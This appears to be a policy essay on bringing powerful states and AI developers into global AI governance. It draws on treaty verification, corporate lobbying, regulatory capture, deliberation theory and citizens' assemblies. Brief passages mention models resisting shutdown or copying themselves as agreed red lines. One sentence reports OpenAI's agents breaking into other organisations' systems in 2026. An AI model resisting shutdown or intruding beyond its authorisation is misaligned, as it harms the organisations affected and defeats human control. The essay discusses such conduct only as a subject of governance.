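In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both countries had the same inspection rights, even though the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles.

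The rules protected secrets on both sides. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and guidance system. Each country could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants, but they stayed outside the buildings. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one. American inspectors there measured vehicles large enough to carry the banned type and X-rayed part of the cargo, so they could identify the missile without learning how to build it.

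American negotiators first demanded the right to inspect anywhere at any time. When the Soviet side began to accept this in 1987, the United States backed away, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right to visit secret American sites. Reciprocity therefore limited what each government was willing to ask for. It also gave both a reason to stay, since a government that left could no longer inspect the other's factories and would free its rival to rebuild.

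Accurate inspections also help to keep honest members in. Suppose that joining and obeying the rules is worth 0.4 to a state, and that cheating in secret would add 3. If inspectors catch half of all cheats and wrongly accuse 6% of honest members, a penalty has to exceed about 6.8 to deter cheating. But with any penalty above about 6.7, an honest state would expect to lose more than 0.4 from false accusations, so it would not join. No penalty can therefore both deter cheating and keep honest states in. If inspectors catch 90% of cheats and wrongly accuse only 1% of honest members, a penalty of 4 deters cheating, and an honest state's expected loss is only 0.04.

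Inspectors could apply the gate method to AI by counting chips and measuring a data centre's power use without looking at the models inside. The method would work less well for the models themselves, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them and send them over a network, whereas a missile is too big to smuggle past a gate.

The 1987 treaty also shows how such an arrangement can end. The inspection rights expired in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and in 2019 it left the treaty. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. An AI agreement between two states could fail for the same reason if a third state caught up.

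### What an AI body could offer

The table lists the main privileges, an example of each, and what other members would lose by granting it.

| Privilege | Example | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted votes | The United States has about 16.5% of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where the biggest decisions need 85% | One member can block reform, including reform of the voting system |
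| Reserved seats | The atomic agency's board | Equal standing among members |
| Confidentiality | Inspectors who stayed outside the missile plants | The public, and perhaps other members, can't check the findings |
| Opt-outs | American law lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection on security grounds | The most sensitive sites may escape, and other states can demand the same |
| Exit clauses | A state can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice | A member can collect the benefits of joining and then leave |

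Reserved seats and confidentiality look like the best concessions, because the leading state still has to follow the same rules as everyone else. A broad opt-out is the worst, since it can remove most of an agreement's depth without reducing its membership. Exit clauses fall in between. They make a commitment less reliable, but a government that distrusts international bodies may refuse to sign anything it can't leave. Requiring notice before a member leaves, with the rules and inspections continuing during that period, would give the other members time to prepare.

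The privileges that are easiest to grant may not be the ones that leading states want. American officials have said they won't cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. A reserved seat wouldn't remove that worry, but a blocking vote would. China seems to care more about status and technical standards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* that a Chinese state-backed academy leads a new effort to develop AI testing at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency. A state that writes the tests can influence what counts as a safe model without a special vote.

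### A seat beside presidents

Companies seldom get votes in intergovernmental bodies, so they seek influence over what those bodies discuss and write. The AI for Good Global Commission, which the ITU launched in July 2026, gives companies unusually high standing. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, chairs it with Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) names Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark among the members. InfoCom's *Η ITU εγκαινιάζει παγκόσμια επιτροπή για την υπεύθυνη ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026) adds the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member.

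The companies gave up almost nothing for their seats on the AI for Good Global Commission. According to its *About the Commission*, the members meet once a year and issue "calls to action". One of their three topics is the right "level and sources of intervention" to make AI development responsible, so the companies will help advise on how much they should be regulated.

On 9 July more than 45 civil society organisations, academics and other experts protested that people like them had been left out. In an open letter, summarised in ECNL's *Calling for meaningful civil society participation* (2026), they accepted that governments and industry were indispensable but argued that they should not shape AI governance alone. Sonia Livingstone, a signatory from the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with vulnerable people hear about harm first. The commission says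 it includes civil society, and its website has said that new commissioners will join.

Poorer countries may see the commission differently. Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, points out that the commission's largest contingent of policymakers is from Africa. For a minister from Togo or Namibia, a yearly meeting with the people who sell chips and cloud services could be more useful than another UN resolution. But Munga also describes the record of the Broadband Commission, on which the new commission is modelled. It made more than 70 recommendations over fifteen years and missed its target of getting everyone online. Only 36% of people in Africa use the internet. If advocacy achieved so little when telecoms companies stood to gain customers, it is unlikely to make AI developers accept limits they don't want.

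### The Partnership on AI

From early on, civil society groups had seats in the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that large American technology companies set up in 2016. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft funded it at first, according to the Partnership. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, VentureBeat (2020) reported.

The digital rights organisation Access Now resigned that October after about a year. In its resignation letter, Access Now said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership agreeing. The Partnership took no position on the issue. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers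 of the technology, and groups campaigning against it, such as the American Civil Liberties Union.

Terah Lyons, who then ran the Partnership, replied that changing industry practice takes a long time and that the work had influenced some companies' choices. She mentioned Facebook and Microsoft's part in a project to detect fake videos, but would not name the companies in her examples on fairness and transparency, so outsiders couldn't check those examples. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend facial recognition sales to American police in June 2020, during mass protests over racial justice. Public pressure explains that timing better than the Partnership's discussions do.

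The Partnership's only Chinese member, the search company Baidu, had already left in June 2020. IndiaAI reported that Baidu blamed its finances, although relations between the US and China were worsening at the time. The Partnership has outlived many predictions of failure and was still adding members in autumn 2026. Its history suggests that a majority of seats gives civil society little influence if the body seeks consensus and companies can decline to agree.

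### Who wrote Europe's code?

Company influence mattered more in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, because regulators now use the code to judge compliance with the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with about 1,000 participants. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reports on an investigation of the process by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which used interviews and lobbying papers. The groups found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts, while other participants mostly voted on questions with emojis during online sessions.

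A European Commission spokesman told Kroet that there had been no favouritism and that every participant had the same chance to contribute, by the same routes. But the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that providers were invited to dedicated workshops, in addition to the plenary meetings, as the code's "main addressees". This contradicts the spokesman's second claim. Providers would have to carry out the measures, so it was reasonable to talk to them separately, but the extra access was still a privilege.

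Critics also said that the companies had used their access to weaken the text. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts narrowed the law they had passed (ANSA, 2025). Campaigners later prepared a complaint about conflicts of interest among consultancies that the Commission had hired to help (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Industry had the opposite complaint, and Meta called one draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

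The companies didn't get everything they wanted, or Meta would have signed. But some of their leverage was avoidable. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argue that some officials measured success by whether big companies signed, which let the companies threaten not to. Since the Act binds non-signatories too, the Commission could have tolerated a few refusals. A body with no law behind it would find refusals much harder to tolerate.

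### Influence and capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, so lobbying alone doesn't qualify. In early 2024, the researchers held 17 anonymous interviews with experts from government, universities and civil society, most of them American. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The researchers showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in US AI policy.

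| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information gets out | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda by persuading officials that regulation would hand victory to China, or by publishing a voluntary policy that lawmakers then use as their starting point. One former congressional staffer said large companies may want to put their existing practices into law, so that they avoid new costs while rivals have to catch up.

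Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American policy. Most worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, while only three discussed companies using rules to shut out competitors. One of those three thought developers weren't trying to do this because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer applies, so the risk of rules that protect the leading companies may be greater now than it seemed in 2024. The interviews, which came from a small, non-random sample, show which channels of influence informed people notice, but not how much any channel changed a law.

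Birhane, Angius and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they call the situation an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. But they say they did not try to measure how far capture has gone. A count of reported cases also can't show how often companies failed to get their way.

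In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the common suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. They used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and law than businesses did. Companies don't seem to dominate public comments through the volume of their evidence, although they may have less need to, since they can also meet officials in private.

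### Should companies be kept out, like tobacco firms?

One argument for including companies is that they know things nobody else does. Officials can't judge the risk of an unreleased model without its developer's test results, and a rule that engineers can't carry out is useless. But the best-informed party also has the most to gain from slanting the facts. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) puts it, the dominant companies that supply the expertise "are not disinterested". Tran and colleagues found that companies cited less evidence than outsiders did, which weakens the argument a little further. However, citations are a poor measure of private knowledge, and the test results that regulators most need are often unpublished.

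Public health officials faced a similar problem with cigarettes. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which took effect in 2005, requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 tell officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and to do so openly. Vranken, in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, wants the EU to restrict technology companies' lobbying in a similar way. Birhane and colleagues also compare AI companies with tobacco companies, which funded research that served their interests.

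The AI industry resembles the tobacco industry in its research funding and lobbying, but governments want different things from the two. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so health ministries want the tobacco industry to shrink. Most governments want more AI, and many use it themselves. Scientists could also study smoking without the companies' help by tracking smokers' health, whereas outsiders can't study a model that a developer uses only internally. And many of the people who know how to make AI safer work for the companies that would have to do it.

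Even the tobacco rule doesn't end all contact, since governments can still require cigarette makers to disclose what is in their products. An AI body could similarly require developers to supply test results and answer questions while independent staff wrote the rules. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought the earliest stage of drafting might matter most, because it fixes the shape of a law. Developers could therefore wait until a draft is finished, then comment on it in public at the same time as everyone else.

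A government can impose those terms on a developer in its own territory or market. An international body with voluntary membership would have to offer something in return, such as confidentiality for trade secrets or early notice of new rules. Either would be a smaller sacrifice for the public than letting the company write the first draft of the rules.

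## Can those who gain from the status quo be persuaded to deliberate?

Tariffs, payments and reserved seats change what a powerful actor gets by joining a governance body, but not its aims. Deliberation, an exchange of reasons in which the parties are open to changing their minds, might change those too. A developer that became convinced its release schedule was reckless would need no penalty to slow down. But an actor that benefits from the status quo has little reason to open it to discussion.

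### Arguing and bargaining

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the most influential account of what deliberation requires. In his view, anyone who makes a serious statement implicitly claims that it is true, appropriate and sincere. A listener can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker is then obliged to give a reason. In an ideal discussion, everyone affected can take part and question anything, and people yield only to the better argument, not to threats or rewards. Habermas meant this ideal as a standard for judging real meetings, though none of them fully meets it.

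The political theorist Jon Elster developed the contrast between arguing and bargaining by studying assemblies that wrote constitutions. At Philadelphia in 1787, Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that the small states might find a foreign ally if the large ones denied them an equal vote. That was bargaining, because the warning had force only if the small states could carry it out. An argument that equal votes were fairer wouldn't have depended on their having an ally. In AI, China would be bargaining if it offered rare earths in exchange for limits on American training runs. Chinese and American engineers would be arguing if they compared test results to find out whether a model resists shutdown.

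*What Deliberative Democracy Means* applies a similar distinction to politics within a country. Citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they must all live under, so asserting power through votes or interest-group deals isn't enough.

Taken strictly, this standard would require a company to ignore its own profits. In 2010, Jane Mansbridge and eight co-authors argued for a looser standard that lets participants state their own interests, since the others can't find a fair solution without knowing what each of them would lose. Even a negotiated compromise can count as deliberative if nobody uses threats to get it. A developer could therefore tell a governance body that a three-month delay would cost it $2 billion, but it couldn't threaten to leave the country if the body recommended one. The looser standard suits AI better, because no frontier developer could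 meet the strict one. It still rules out much of what companies and governments do to each other now, including American tariff threats over European fines.

### Refusing, stalling and sitting through it

The easiest way to avoid deliberating is to decline the invitation. If that would look bad, delay works nearly as well, because the existing arrangements continue during the talks. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any state that wants such weapons can prevent a result. An actor can also take part politely without changing anything. The United States sent an adviser to the UN's dialogue in Geneva, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone in Washington considered what the other delegates said.

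An actor that benefits from the present rules may still do better by taking part in deliberation if staying away risks a harsher law. Suppose a developer values the present rules at 10, and an honest discussion has an even chance of producing a rule it values at 7. Taking part is worth 8.5, so the developer stays away. But if staying away carries a 30% chance of a harsher law that it values at 4, staying away is worth only 8.2, and the developer joins the discussion. Joining is the better choice whenever the chance of the harsher law is above 25%.

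But if lawmakers drop their bill as soon as the developer turns up, the developer can keep the full 10 by attending and blocking any agreement. Lawmakers therefore have to maintain the threat until the discussion produces a result. In *Activists' Views of Deliberation* (Levine and Nierras, 2007), the South African activist Fatma Yusuf described a similar problem. Her country had set up an inclusive forum for unions, business and government, but she complained that the government's representatives usually hijacked the issues.

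In a 2001 essay, the American philosopher Iris Marion Young made the general case against trusting such meetings through an imagined argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist. The activist first objects that many meetings exclude the people they affect. Meetings open to everyone still favour participants with money, time and expertise. Even a fair meeting usually starts from a narrow set of options left by earlier decisions, and its members may unknowingly share assumptions that suit the powerful. The activist therefore prefers protest to discussion with people who benefit from existing power structures. In *Desafios ativistas à democracia deliberativa*, the Portuguese version of the essay, Young (2014) credits courageous activism with the eight-hour day and votes for women.

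Young ended by asserting that a full theory of democracy needs both characters, the activist and the deliberative democrat, as Drake (2007) notes in *Group Difference and Institutional Accommodation*. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, continued the exchange on behalf of the deliberative democrat and challenged the activist in return. But neither character has a procedure for deciding when to stop talking and start applying pressure.

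### Fung's four principles

Fung (2005), in *Deliberation Before the Revolution*, tries to supply one. He rejects relying on argument alone when nobody else will listen, which he compares to unilateral disarmament. He also rejects waiting to deliberate until society is equal, because people who behave like everyone else in the meantime will never bring that society closer. His model is civil disobedience, in which people who respect the law break it reluctantly and within limits. A believer in deliberation may likewise use pressure, subject to four principles.

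Suppose a governance body invites a developer to discuss safety rules for models that it uses only internally, and the developer declines. Under the principle of fidelity, the body should stay committed to deliberation even though it sometimes leads to bad decisions, and should improve existing institutions instead of overthrowing them. It should therefore plan a discussion that the developer might win. Under the principle of charity, the body should assume good faith until the developer shows otherwise. The developer may have declined because its lawyers worry about trade secrets, and a closed session might satisfy them.

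Exhaustion means that the body must make reasonable attempts of this kind before it applies pressure. Proportionality means that the pressure should match how far the developer rejects discussion. If the developer sends someone with no authority to discuss the rules, the body might publish the minutes. If the developer refuses all contact, the body could rally its customers or ask legislators to summon its executives. The pressure should aim to get the developer to give reasons and listen to them, so easing it as soon as executives attend a meeting would reward them for attendance alone.

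Fung's main example is a dispute over wages at Harvard. In May 2000, a committee of three administrators and five professors concluded that the university already paid fairly. Students and workers had met administrators dozens of times without getting a living wage onto the agenda, and in 2001 they occupied the administration's offices for 21 days. Harvard's president objected that coercion had no place in a community of reasoned discussion. The university then set up a second committee, which included four students and three union members as well as ten professors and two administrators. It found that Harvard's pay practices fell short of those of a good employer.

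The Harvard sit-in plausibly produced a better discussion, although Fung admits that the protesters wanted higher wages more than they wanted deliberation. Harvard was also unusually easy to embarrass because its leaders had publicly claimed to base their decisions on reason. Developers that advertise their commitment to safety can be embarrassed in a similar way, but a government that openly rejects global governance is much harder to embarrass.

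Fung accepts that some actors are so hostile, or so much stronger than everyone else, that pressure won't get them to deliberate. In those cases his principles no longer apply, and activists can use any tactic that ordinary political ethics allows. He puts the bodies that govern world trade and finance in this category and doesn't expect them to deliberate fairly in the foreseeable future. Negotiations over binding limits on frontier AI would probably belong in it too, at least while both leading states regard their position in the AI race as a matter of national security.

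The scheme's weak point is that whoever applies the pressure also judges whether persuasion has failed. Levine, in *Archon Fung*, endorses Fung's argument but worries more about giving up too soon. Activists who skip the discussion assume they already know what justice requires, and he thinks victories won by mobilisation alone tend not to last. A campaigner certain that AI will kill everyone, or an official certain that regulation will hand the future to China, could easily decide after one bad meeting that the other side cannot be persuaded.

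### Who pushes back inside the room?

A discussion can be unfair even when the powerful attend. Fung and Wright (2003), in *Deepening Democracy*, argue that collaboration generally fails without "countervailing power", meaning anything that reduces the advantages of the stronger participants. Without it, those participants will limit the agenda, choose who attends and treat the results as mere advice, so replacing a regulator with local talks can amount to deregulation.

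Their example of the dispute this causes comes from Quincy, a logging town in California. After years of bitter conflict over the forests, about twenty environmentalists, timber businessmen and officials began meeting in the local library. They agreed on a plan for 2.5 million acres that protected the roadless areas and let loggers thin out young trees and deadwood, which would also slow fires. National environmental groups opposed it. They were strong in Washington, and feared that industry would dominate similar talks in the many places with no organised environmentalists. Congress still adopted the plan in 1998.

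Both sides made a valid point, since the talks in Quincy worked partly because local environmentalists could negotiate as equals. The participants also had a strong reason to compromise. A fire had destroyed spotted owl habitat that the environmentalists had been trying to protect from loggers, so continued deadlock threatened the forest that both groups wanted.

Fung and Wright add that groups skilled at fighting their opponents can't easily turn to solving problems with them. These groups' supporters expect victories, and cooperating with opponents could compromise the purity of their cause. In AI, few groups can both apply political pressure and assess technical evidence. Campaigners can mobilise voters and legislators, but most couldn't dispute a developer's test results in detail. METR and the other evaluators can, but they see those results only because the developer lets them. A body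 that wanted real discussion with developers could pay for independent experts to advise the public's representatives, and let those representatives help set the agenda.

### Has argument ever moved a state?

States are harder to embarrass than universities. Many scholars assume that states either calculate their interests or follow norms. In *Let's Argue!*, Risse (2000) proposes a third possibility, that governments argue about what is true or right and sometimes change their view of their own interests. One of his cases is German unification. In spring 1990, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, opposed NATO membership for a united Germany. At a summit in Washington on 31 May, President George H. W. Bush argued that the principles both governments had accepted at Helsinki in 1975 gave every country the right to choose its alliances. Gorbachev agreed, to the dismay of some of his advisers.

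The case is striking because Gorbachev had made no trade at that moment. But the Soviet Union was getting weaker, he wanted Western help, and West Germany later promised 12 billion marks towards the withdrawal of Soviet troops, plus an interest-free loan. The argument may have given him an honourable way to accept something he could no longer prevent without intolerable consequences.

The negotiations over the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, provide a broader test. In 1994 a UN commission of lawyers proposed a weak court that would have depended heavily on the consent of states and the Security Council. The statute adopted in Rome in July 1998 created a much stronger court, whose prosecutor can open an investigation with the judges' approval, without waiting for states or the Security Council. In a 2009 article, Nicole Deitelhoff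 argues that small and middle-sized states, working with campaign groups, turned a negotiation about sovereignty into a discussion of what a fair court needs, and so created "islands of persuasion" where many governments changed their minds.

States adopted the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States and China voted against it, and Russia voted in favour but never ratified it. Britain and France were the only permanent members of the Security Council to join the court, and persuasion was not the only reason they did. Britain sided with the reformers after Labour won the 1997 election. France obtained a clause that let new members refuse the court's jurisdiction over war crimes for seven years. The states that changed their minds most freely had few soldiers abroad and so had less to fear from prosecution.

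Hanrieder (2011) makes a deeper objection to this kind of research in *The false promise of the better argument*. She argues that nobody can observe genuine persuasion, so scholars who look for it end up relying on their own view of which argument was better. Many governments came to support a stronger court, and pure bargaining theory has trouble explaining why those that received nothing in return did so. But we can't tell from their votes how many were convinced and how many merely didn't want to be seen resisting.

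### What hypocrites have to concede

Elster's best-known claim avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. In public, even a selfish speaker has to appeal to the common good, and Elster thought this "civilizing force of hypocrisy" pushes him towards fairer proposals. Listeners won't believe the appeal if it matches his interest too perfectly, so he has to concede something. He also can't easily drop a principle once it begins to favour someone else.

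Answering a state's stated objections may not persuade it to join an institution, as American opposition to the International Criminal Court suggests. *The International Criminal Court and the Political Economy of Antitreaty Discourse* examined public statements by US officials between February 2001 and February 2003. About 80% of the officials' leading arguments concerned unfair procedures or the risk of an abusive prosecutor. Other governments could answer these claims about justice, for example by pointing to the judges' control over the prosecutor. The answers didn't persuade the United States to join, which suggests that its main objection was a different one, probably to any foreign court trying American soldiers.

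The United States then sought immunity for its personnel. Bower, in *Arguing with Law*, treats this effort as a hard case for his view that legal arguments carry special weight. In 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of a UN mission in Bosnia to press the Security Council to exempt peacekeepers from states outside the court. The Council gave in, granting the exemption for a year and renewing it in 2003. After photographs appeared of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could no longer persuade enough Council members to renew the exemption, and it withdrew its request in June 2004. By then, however, it had persuaded or pressed dozens of governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court, so the defeat did it little harm.

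The same pressure already works on AI developers in a small way, such as when British parliamentarians held Google to its Seoul commitments. A developer that says it keeps its models secret only for security reasons will find it awkward to refuse an inspector with a security clearance.

### Scientists across the divide

The clearest deliberation about AI between Americans and Chinese has taken place among people who cannot commit their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety first met in Britain in October 2023 and have included the Western computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. At later meetings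 in Venice and Shanghai, participants called for emergency plans and for developers to show that a system is safe before deploying it. The Financial Times reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere also met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023.

Most of the scientists who signed these statements were already worried about AI, so their agreement is weak evidence that argument could persuade someone who wasn't. A red line on serious cyberattacks, also agreed in Beijing, did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into other organisations' systems in 2026. Such dialogues might still matter if a government later looks for ideas.

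That happened at the end of the Cold War. From the early 1980s, Western arms-control specialists and Soviet researchers discussed "common security", the idea that neither side can be safe while the other feels threatened. Their talks had almost no effect on Soviet policy until Gorbachev, who already wanted reform, came to power in 1985. His government took up the idea quickly because a few people at the top made the decisions. In the United States, the same specialists reached politicians easily but never built a lasting majority. If the pattern holds for AI, Chinese policy could change faster than American policy once the leadership is receptive, and until then the scientists will seem to achieve nothing. Yao at least has some standing with the Chinese leadership, as Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of congratulation in 2024.

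Scientists from rival states find it easier to agree when the question is technical. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva to work out whether a network of monitoring posts could detect secret nuclear tests. They agreed that some 170 land posts and ten ships could detect most explosions down to about five kilotons, and formal negotiations on a test ban began that autumn. Within months, new American data suggested that underground tests would be harder to detect than the experts had thought. The two sides then disagreed over how many inspections to allow, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not ban underground tests. The experts had made negotiation possible, but they couldn't settle how much risk of cheating each government should accept.

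A conference in Singapore in April 2025 did something similar on a smaller scale. More than 100 people, including researchers from American developers and Chinese universities, drew up a shared list of priorities for safety research, such as better ways of testing models and monitoring them in use. Companies that compete over products could agree on these priorities because they don't lose customers when a rival's tests improve.

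### When companies ask the public

Several developers have invited members of the public to deliberate about AI, with the company deciding what to do with the results. These exercises are poor evidence that powerful actors can be persuaded to deliberate, because the companies don't take part in the deliberation.

| Organiser | Who took part | Question | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023–24 | Ten teams, each with a $100,000 grant, tried out methods on the public | How could the public help to decide the rules that AI systems follow? | OpenAI set up a team to collect public views; it changed some of its rules after a survey in 2025 |
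| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Which principles should a chatbot follow? | An experimental model; later, one new principle for Claude |
| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | More than 1,500 people in four countries | How should chatbots give advice and imitate people? | Published results, without a binding commitment to act on them |

Anthropic's exercise had the most traceable effect. Participants proposed statements and voted on one another's, and the company trained a small model on the principles that won broad support. About half of these overlapped with the principles Anthropic had written itself. This model was as capable as one trained on the company's list and showed less social bias in tests. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on respecting disability rights to those it used for Claude, and credited the exercise. But the participants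 couldn't reply to one another's statements, so they had little chance to change anyone's mind.

Each company chose its own question, and all three asked how a chatbot should behave. None asked whether to train a more powerful model, how fast to do so, or who should be able to stop it. José Benedito de Oliveira, a Brazilian activist whom Levine and Nierras interviewed, made a similar complaint about Porto Alegre's participatory budget, which lets residents decide part of the city's spending. He compared it to a party where citizens are let into the hallway but not the main room.

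A company could reasonably argue that a thousand members of the public are better placed to judge how a chatbot should behave than whether a training run is safe. That is a good reason to give them expert help and more time, but a weaker one for letting the company alone decide which questions they may discuss, because accepting some risk of catastrophe isn't a purely technical decision.

### Citizens' assemblies

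A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people that time and help. Organisers select members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear from experts and opposing interest groups before making recommendations. In early 2024, during its presidency of the Council of the EU, Belgium's government convened 60 randomly chosen residents to discuss European policy on AI. The campaign group Connected by Data organised a smaller British panel around the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the panel called for a global body to govern AI. Connected by Data and others have since proposed a global assembly on AI. A global assembly on climate change met in 2021, with 100 members chosen by lottery from around the world.

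An assembly has no power over a developer, so its influence depends on who has promised to respond. Ireland's parliament took up its assembly's proposals on abortion, and voters approved a change to the constitution in 2018. Irish politicians knew that a referendum was possible and that voters might agree with the assembly. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened many others. A global assembly on AI would have no electorate behind it, and the US government could ignore its report as easily as it ignores UN resolutions. A national assembly in the United States would have a better chance, since members of Congress need votes from people much like the assembly's members.

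Ireland's constitutional convention of 2012 to 2014 also brought together the powerful and the public, with 33 politicians, 66 citizens and a chair. The politicians had to explain themselves to people who wanted nothing from them, and some then defended the results in parliament. One recommendation led to the referendum that legalised same-sex marriage in 2015. An AI assembly could reserve a minority of seats for developers' staff and officials. They would have expertise and confidence that the other members lacked, so the assembly would need trained facilitators and its own technical advisers.

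### When would a satisfied actor listen?

These cases are few, and scholars often picked them because something interesting happened. They suggest that a satisfied actor is more likely to deliberate under four conditions, the most important being that it would suffer if it didn't. Harvard's leaders set up a better committee after three weeks of occupation, and Quincy's loggers and environmentalists began talking when deadlock was hurting both. The prospect of harm gives the actor a reason to keep talking long enough for arguments to have some effect, though it doesn't open anyone's mind by itself.

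An actor also listens more when it's unsure where its own interests lie. Gorbachev was rethinking what Soviet security required, and many of the governments that came to support the Criminal Court had no settled position to defend. The "veil of ignorance" is an extreme version of this, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The United States and China are in a fairly similar position when they define an "incident" for their channel. Neither government knows whether its own developer's agents or the other country's will cause the next serious break-in, so each has reason to want a definition it could accept as either culprit or victim. By contrast, the United States has a good idea of what it would lose by slowing its training runs.

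A narrow technical agenda helps because engineers can correct one another without touching what their governments care about most. Risse (2004), in *Global Governance and Communicative Action*, calls arguing and persuasion tools of "soft steering" that can help institutions solve problems and give more people a voice. Soft steering could plausibly produce common tests for dangerous abilities, but the nuclear experts of 1958 show why it might not produce agreement on what to do when a model fails a test.

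Publicity makes selfish arguments harder to use, but it also makes speakers reluctant to change their minds. The Philadelphia convention met behind closed doors, and James Madison said later that delegates who had committed themselves in public would have felt obliged to stick to their positions. The French assembly of 1789 debated in front of noisy crowds, and Elster found loftier arguments there but also more posturing. A body that deals with developers could hold its technical sessions in private, then require each participant to publish the reasons for its final position. An executive could then admit a weakness without seeing it reported in the news, but would still have to defend any refusal by the company in public.

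## Do arguments from fairness move the powerful?

An executive or minister who has to defend in public a refusal to join a governance body will often have to answer the complaint that the refusal is unfair. A few companies in two countries are building a technology that will affect nearly everyone, and most people have no say in how the companies build it. That may be unjust, but it doesn't follow that the companies and their governments have any reason to share control.

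### The case for sharing control

Part of the fairness argument is about procedure. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) says that in a democracy, those affected should have a say in decisions, and whoever carries them out should be effective, open and accountable. AI governance does badly at giving those affected a say. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) noted that most discussion of AI regulation took place in countries with a combined 1.3 billion people, while 6.7 billion lived in low- and middle-income countries.

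Giving everyone a say doesn't settle what the rules should be. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents, beliefs or social position. They couldn't favour themselves, just as someone cutting a cake has to cut it fairly if they don't know which slice they will get. Rawls thought they would choose equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow only those inequalities that most benefit the worst-off.

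The economist John Harsanyi disagreed with Rawls about which rule people would choose. Suppose one rule gives nine countries 10 each and a tenth country 1, while another gives all ten countries 6. Rawls thought people would choose the second rule, in case they turned out to live in the tenth country. Harsanyi thought they would choose the first, because its average is 9.1 rather than 6.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) applies the veil of ignorance to AI. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to want AI that is safe and open to human control. He suggests more tentatively that they would also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. Under a strong version of that principle, AI would have to benefit the world's worst-off people to count as aligned with human values.

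This goes further than Rawls did. He designed the veil for a single society and later rejected extending his rule about the worst-off to the whole world. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that scholars also dispute whether his principles govern private companies. A developer could therefore accept Rawls's theory and still deny that it owes anything to people in other countries.

Fairness and safety can also conflict. Gruver-Barr and LaForge want AI to be open and criticise licensing and pauses because these measures could widen the gap between rich and poor. A body that tried to meet their demands might have to spread the same models that a safety body would want to restrict.

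### Why should the strong reason as if they were weak?

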